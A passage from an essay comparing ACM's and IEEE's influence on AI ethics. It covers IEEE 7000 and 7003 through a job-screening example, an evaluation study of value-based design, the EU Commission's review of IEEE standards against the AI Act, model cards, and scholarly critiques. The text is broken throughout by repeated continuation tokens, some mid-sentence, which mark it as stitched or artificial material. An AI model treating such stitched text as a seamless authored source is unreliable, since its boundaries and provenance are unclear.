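A newer project, P8000.1, would create a standard method for assessing how trustworthy an AI system is. The Standards Board approved a modified version of the project in September 2025, and IEEE reports that the working group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026. P7003 took almost three years to go from first draft to board approval. At that pace, P8000.1 would be approved in early 2029.

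### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a company plans to rank applicants for warehouse jobs with software trained on ten years of its own hiring decisions. Recruiters will interview only the top-ranked applicants.

Under IEEE 7000, the team would begin with the people affected, including rejected applicants. In answering the utilitarian question, the team might find that if many employers bought the same software, they could all reject the same person for the same reason. In answering the virtue question, it might worry that recruiters will stop using their own judgment. From the duty question, it might conclude that nobody should lose a job opportunity because they cared for a sick parent.

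That last concern belongs to the core value of fairness. The team could write a requirement that a career break must not lower an applicant's rank. One threat is that past recruiters marked people down for career breaks and the software has learned to do the same. Deleting the field for career breaks won't be enough, because the software can infer them from employment dates. As a control, the team could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a career break and compare the ranks. The team would record the value, requirement, threat and control together in the Value Register.

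With 7003, the team would compare outcomes across groups. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and the software shortlists 120 men and 60 women, all of them qualified. The shortlist fails a fairness test that compares all applicants, because it includes 20% of the men but only 15% of the women. If 240 of the men and 120 of the women who applied were qualified, the same shortlist passes a test that compares only qualified applicants, because it includes half of them in each group.

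The team would have to choose a measure and defend it in the Bias Profile. The team should also ask who decided which applicants were "qualified", since past recruiters may have been biased about that too. It would state that it had tested the software only for warehouse jobs, and warn recruiters that a high score means an applicant resembles people the company hired before, which is not the same as being good at the job.

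ACM's 2022 principles would lead the same team to many of the same concerns. They call for systems that the people affected consider legitimate, records that auditors can use, and attention to more than accuracy. But only IEEE prescribes the questions to ask, the order of the work and the documents to produce, so a manager who wanted to comply with ACM's principles would have to devise these.

ACM is more definite about some conclusions, however. If the company also wanted to infer applicants' personalities from photographs of their faces, ACM's statement would rule it out. A team using IEEE 7000 should also reject the idea when it asks whether the system is good for society, but a team keen on the product could answer yes and proceed with all the required documentation complete.

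### Does the method work?

The best evidence comes from *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023), which compared the three questions with product roadmapping, a common way of planning a product's features. The participants were 71 master's students in information systems, who worked on a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine service. Because the telemedicine students worked in 18 teams, the study produced 54 sets of results.

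After about six hours of lectures on planning, the students drew up a roadmap based on technology, competitors and users' needs. Some weeks later they had six hours of teaching on ethics and analysed the same product with the three questions. The researchers counted an idea only the first time a participant had it, so the ethics figures below include only new ideas.

| Average per participant or team | Roadmap | Ethical questions |
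|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas relating to a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The utilitarian question produced about half of the new value ideas, and the duty question produced the fewest. Only 1.1% of value ideas in the ethical analysis concerned the environment, even though a smart teddy bear eventually becomes electronic waste.

The differences are large, but the design exaggerates what the philosophy contributed. Every student did the roadmap first, so they had had more teaching and more time to think about the product when they did the ethical analysis. More importantly, students were asked for harms in the ethical analysis but not in the roadmap. A fairer comparison would randomly assign some students to list harms without any ethical theory. That would probably close much of the gap on harms, though perhaps less of the gap on unusual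 values such as patience, since nearly all the virtues came from the virtue question.

Spiekermann and Winkler had earlier reported "10 times more value harm detection" than with ordinary methods. The 2023 figures don't support such a ratio, because the roadmaps contained no harms.

The study also covers only the search for values, and did not test whether teams rank those values well, design effective controls or end up with less harmful products. The only evidence on those points comes from case studies. The technical head of UNICEF's Yoma platform told Spiekermann that he would "definitely use it again", and that it would change 80–85% of how one designs a system. These comments suggest that the method is useful, but also that adopting it takes a lot of work. Managers at a telemedicine company that had already fixed its business purpose were less willing to change course.

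### Objections

One objection is that IEEE 7000 is voluntary. IEEE points out in the notice at the front of the standard that governments can refer to its standards in law and that companies can use them to regulate themselves. In 2025, it also published IEEE 3119, a standard for procuring AI. All of these routes depend on governments, companies or buyers deciding to require the standards.

IEEE defends its slowness by saying that a standard represents a consensus, so even its replies to comments need agreement from a balance of interests. But consensus can take less than eight years, as a separate standard on evaluating the fairness of machine learning shows. That standard, which specifies measures and how to calculate them, took about two and a half years from project approval to publication in May 2025. P7022, on generative and agentic AI, is unfinished, although companies already use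 both.

The most serious objection to 7000 is that it doesn't settle which values to choose. A company can follow every step and still pick values that suit it. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that ready-made lists narrow people's thinking. In their example, students who read a list of values named privacy as the main ethical issue for a shop's location-tracking system. Students who instead visited the shop and talked to its elderly customers found that helpfulness mattered most. But the visit could explain the difference just as well as the list could. A better reply is that 7000 requires teams to give priority to legal requirements, which sets a minimum wherever the law is adequate. Beyond that minimum, an assessor can confirm that a company followed the procedure, but this doesn't show whether it chose well.

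Access is the easiest problem to fix. IEEE normally sells its standards, which makes it hard for job applicants or campaigners to check what a company claims to follow. Even the European Commission's researchers could not examine IEEE's texts in detail for their first survey in 2021, because they lacked complete copies. IEEE has since made 7003, its standard on bias, free to download through its GET Program.

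## Which approach has had more influence

"Influence" could mean that a regulator cites a document or copies its text, that a company changes how it works, or that fewer people suffer harm. Each is harder to show than the one before, and there is almost no evidence about harm. No published study appears to compare the influence of ACM and IEEE directly, so the comparison has to rely on signs of influence in official rules, other professional bodies, company practice and practitioners' working habits. The societies' claims about themselves deserve less weight than outside evidence.

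### Official rules

IEEE's documents have had one unusually careful outside review, by Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. In 2023 they compared five IEEE standards and three sets of certification criteria with the draft of the EU's AI Act. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but leaves the technical detail to standards. The JRC wanted to know whether IEEE had already written some of that detail.

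Two experts read each document separately, filled in the same questionnaire, and agreed on a score for each relevant article of the Act. A score of 1 meant that the document covered the whole article in ideal detail. Each score was roughly breadth of coverage multiplied by depth, so a document that covered three-quarters of an article at three-quarters of the ideal depth would get about 0.56. Other experts then compared the most useful documents with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write many AI standards together.

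The reviewers singled out three standards, two of them still drafts. A dash means they gave no score because the standard said little on the subject.

| Requirement in the draft Act | 7000 | P7001 | P7003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 |
| Data and data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.75 | – |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
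| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 |

P7001 did best on record-keeping because it specifies what a system should log about its decisions and internal events, which the reviewers had rarely seen elsewhere. Although P7001 is about transparency, it did poorly on the Act's transparency article, which requires specific items in the instructions for use. P7001 mostly covers how to explain a system's behaviour.

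The reviewers liked IEEE 7000 because it focused on the product, whereas the ISO/IEC guidance focused on risks to the organisation. They valued P7003 because bias is relevant to nearly every requirement in the Act, and because the planned ISO/IEC specification was then little more than an outline.

The reviewers also found that a European version of 7000 would have to put health, safety and fundamental rights first, and that P7001 had little on how people could intervene in a running system. They still encouraged European standards bodies to look for ways to use all three.

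Those bodies have mostly not done so. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the Act through a joint committee. They aim to produce harmonised standards, which the EU cites in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, and the European Commission explains that the authorities must then disprove this. A company does not gain this presumption by following a code of ethics or holding an IEEE certificate.

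IEEE 7000 had the easiest route to European adoption because ISO and IEC had already adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022, and European bodies can adopt international standards in full. Yet *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists no adopted IEEE standard among the committee's major standards, whether published or in development.

The clearest trace of 7000 is in a European standard on the skills of AI ethicists. The September 2025 draft, CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), recommends that ethicists promote roles described in 7000, such as value leads and transparency managers, and an annex discusses how the two documents relate. But the draft has no "normative references", meaning other documents that a user must follow to comply. The final version has been valid in Estonia since August 2026. The Estonian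 catalogue entry, EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), does not link it to any EU law, so a company that follows the standard is not presumed to comply with the Act.

IEEE's ethics work is less visible in the standards that matter more legally. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the law's timetable, only one of the standards requested for the Act was finished as of October 2026. It covers quality management for AI providers. The guide calls it harmonised, but the catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists it as "Not Harmonized", so it may not yet carry the legal presumption. The standard's October 2025 draft has annexes comparing it with two ISO and ISO/IEC management standards, but none comparing it with an IEEE standard.

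CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers the subject on which IEEE 7000 scored best. It has an annex on ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, but none on IEEE 7000. It takes definitions of terms such as "testing" from software standards that IEEE produced with ISO and IEC. IEEE's ordinary engineering work has therefore influenced this draft more visibly than its work on ethics.

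The draft does share a weakness with 7000. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable, so much of the value judgment stays with the company. The drafters attribute their approach to product-safety rules, and anyone writing one standard for every kind of AI system would run into the same problem, so the similarity probably isn't a sign of borrowing.

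IEEE lost its lead on bias standards. In 2023 its draft was well ahead of the ISO/IEC specification, but ISO and IEC published theirs in 2024, and IEEE did not publish its standard, 7003, until January 2025. By then the European committee had begun its own bias standard. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of that project to 5 November 2024, about five weeks before IEEE's board approved 7003.

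The committee has not singled out IEEE, as it also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The European Commission also judged that the goals of 42001, the main ISO/IEC standard on managing AI, didn't match the Act's. But ISO and IEC have standing agreements with the European bodies, which give their texts a regular route into European standards. The JRC may also be paying less attention to IEEE. Its later brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, doesn't mention P7001 under record-keeping, where that draft had scored 0.75.

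The remaining standards could still include IEEE's text. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. However, CEN and CENELEC are rushing to finish the standards, which makes this a poor time to introduce a long document from outside. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, in October 2025 they asked for a small group of experts already on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a public consultation goes well, they will skip the final vote and leave comments for the next edition.

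Outsiders also struggle to see which sources the drafters used. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked for more openness about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

IEEE makes a larger claim, that EAD informed the AI principles that member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019. The 2016 and 2017 drafts of EAD could have informed the principles, but the first edition appeared in March 2019, after the OECD's expert group had finished its proposals.

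The principles mention neither IEEE nor ACM. An OECD book from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, lists EAD and USACM's 2017 statement on algorithms among many sets of guidelines, so OECD staff knew of both documents. Similar content is weak evidence of influence, because by then most guidelines resembled one another. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 of them and found transparency in 73. IEEE's claim is plausible, but the same evidence would support a similar claim by ACM.

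ACM's Code and policy statements have had little visible influence on legislation, and no major AI law appears to cite them. Model cards, an idea from ACM's conferences, have had more influence. The AI Act's recital 89, part of its explanatory preamble, encourages developers of free and open-source AI components to use "model cards and data sheets". California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets developers make some required disclosures in a model card. Neither law requires model cards, but both treat them as an established practice.

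### Other professional bodies

ACM's Code has spread more widely among professional societies than any comparable IEEE document. In 2020 the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), whose members are mostly national computing societies, adopted a code it had adapted from ACM's. IFIP kept the division into general principles, professional responsibilities, leadership and compliance, and much of the wording. The Institute of Information Technology Professionals South Africa (IITPSA) has in turn drawn on IFIP's code, so its members can have duties that originated in ACM's.

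This is strong evidence of influence on texts, because the borrowing is open and the wording matches, but weaker evidence of influence on conduct. IFIP's members are societies, so each one decides whether to adopt the code and how to discipline people who break it. Some, such as the British Computer Society, prefer their own rules. In the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, reading the ACM Code made no measurable difference to developers' decisions, so there is little reason to expect more from an adapted version.

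IEEE's code of ethics does not appear to have spread in the same way. The nearest equivalent is that ISO and IEC adopted the IEEE 7000 standard, which put an IEEE text before national standards bodies around the world. Universities have long used the joint Software Engineering Code in teaching, but it belongs to both societies, so it doesn't help show which has had more influence.

### Company practice

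Model cards are the strongest example of ACM's influence. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), a paper at the conference now called FAccT. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, data, testing, and known limits and ethical problems. The central idea was to report results separately for different groups, such as older women or darker-skinned men, because a good average can hide poor performance for some of them. The paper included example cards for two systems, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

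The format spread widely. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, built model cards into its pages, and Meta included one with its Llama 2 models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a much longer "system card" and credited model cards as an inspiration. Leading developers now routinely publish such documents with new models, often with long sections on dangerous capabilities, a subject the 2019 paper did not cover.

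Many companies use the name "model card" without including all the content it was meant to cover. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that people filled in the section on training most consistently and often left out limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Those sections are among the most important for deciding whether a model is safe to use. ACM has no process for checking model cards, and a company can call almost any document a model card.

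Whether ACM deserves the credit is debatable. Eight of the paper's nine authors gave Google addresses, and they had posted it online before the conference. ACM didn't commission the work, vote on it or adopt it as policy. Google could have promoted model cards without ACM, as companies have done with many of their own tools. But the conference provided peer review and an audience from several disciplines, and it made documentation a respectable research topic. IEEE's standards also depend on volunteers with other employers, so it would be unfair to discount ACM's case just because company researchers did the work.

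IEEE publishes its standards and takes responsibility for them, while ACM only published the paper on model cards. The success of model cards is good evidence that an ACM conference can spread useful practices, but it provides very little evidence of how much influence ACM's Code or policy statements have had.

There is less evidence of IEEE's influence in companies. The City of Vienna was an early user of CertifAIEd. Soler Garrido and colleagues noted that organisations had already put 7000 into practice, and case studies by its drafters also suggest this. The draft of 7001 that Soler Garrido's team reviewed illustrated its requirements with scenarios such as a credit-scoring system and a security robot, but there is little public evidence of companies applying the finished standard.

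But the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Model cards are public by design, whereas a company can follow IEEE 7000 or 7001 without telling anyone. An IEEE process may also change a product more than a model card does, since a team can write the card after making all the important decisions. Even so, a standard that companies use only in private does little to help customers or regulators, and IEEE has not shown that private use is common.

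### Practitioners

Surveys of people who build AI usually ask about ethics in general, so it is hard to tell how many know either society's documents. In *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2023), Pant, Hoda and colleagues surveyed 100 AI practitioners. Most reported reasonable familiarity with AI ethics, which they attributed mainly to workplace rules and policies. Privacy and security was the principle most of them knew about.

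A survey of 100 people can't give precise figures for a worldwide workforce, and people tend to overstate their familiarity with things they feel they should know. Even so, if employers are the main source of ethical guidance, a society will reach more practitioners by getting its material into company procedures than by addressing individuals. That favours IEEE's strategy in principle, though model cards became part of company procedures without a formal standard. It also means practitioners may use ideas from either society without knowing where they came from, so low recognition would not prove a lack of influence.

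### Published assessments

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt gave the best-known argument for doubting both societies in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, but he argued that AI development lacks medicine's shared aim of promoting patients' health, its long professional history, its tested methods for turning principles into practice, and its legal and professional penalties. An AI developer's duties to an employer can conflict with the interests of the people a system affects. Mittelstadt suggested licensing developers of high-risk AI and focusing more on the ethics of organisations than on that of individual professionals.

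His argument applies more strongly to ACM's Code than to IEEE's standards. IEEE 7000, which came out two years later, is a direct attempt to supply the missing method and is addressed to organisations, but it doesn't provide penalties or a shared aim. ACM can at least expel a member, though few people use its complaints procedure.

Elizabeth Seger's reply, *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), accepted that principles are a poor starting point for writing detailed rules, but argued that their main value lies in shaping the culture of AI development. This is a reasonable defence of ACM's approach, and the spread of its Code to other societies fits it. But cultural influence is slow and diffuse, so almost any outcome can seem consistent with her argument. A study that followed developers for several years, at companies that actively use a code and companies that don't,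 would be a much better test.

In *The Role of Professional Norms in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt pointed out that AI has no single established profession, and that its norms come from companies and their employees as well as from societies such as ACM and IEEE. They argued that these norms can help govern AI, but that their effect depends on ways of holding people to account. Neither society had much means of doing so in 2019, and IEEE's later standards are still voluntary.

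Giving standards legal force would leave some objections unresolved. The essay *Standardised bias?* reports an argument that European standards bodies face a dilemma over questions such as which biases are acceptable. They arguably lack the legitimacy to decide these questions themselves, and may be unable to find a consensus among groups with conflicting interests. IEEE would face the same dilemma if the EU adopted its text, with even less of a public mandate. ACM largely avoids the dilemma by leaving such choices to others, but this also makes its principles hard to enforce.
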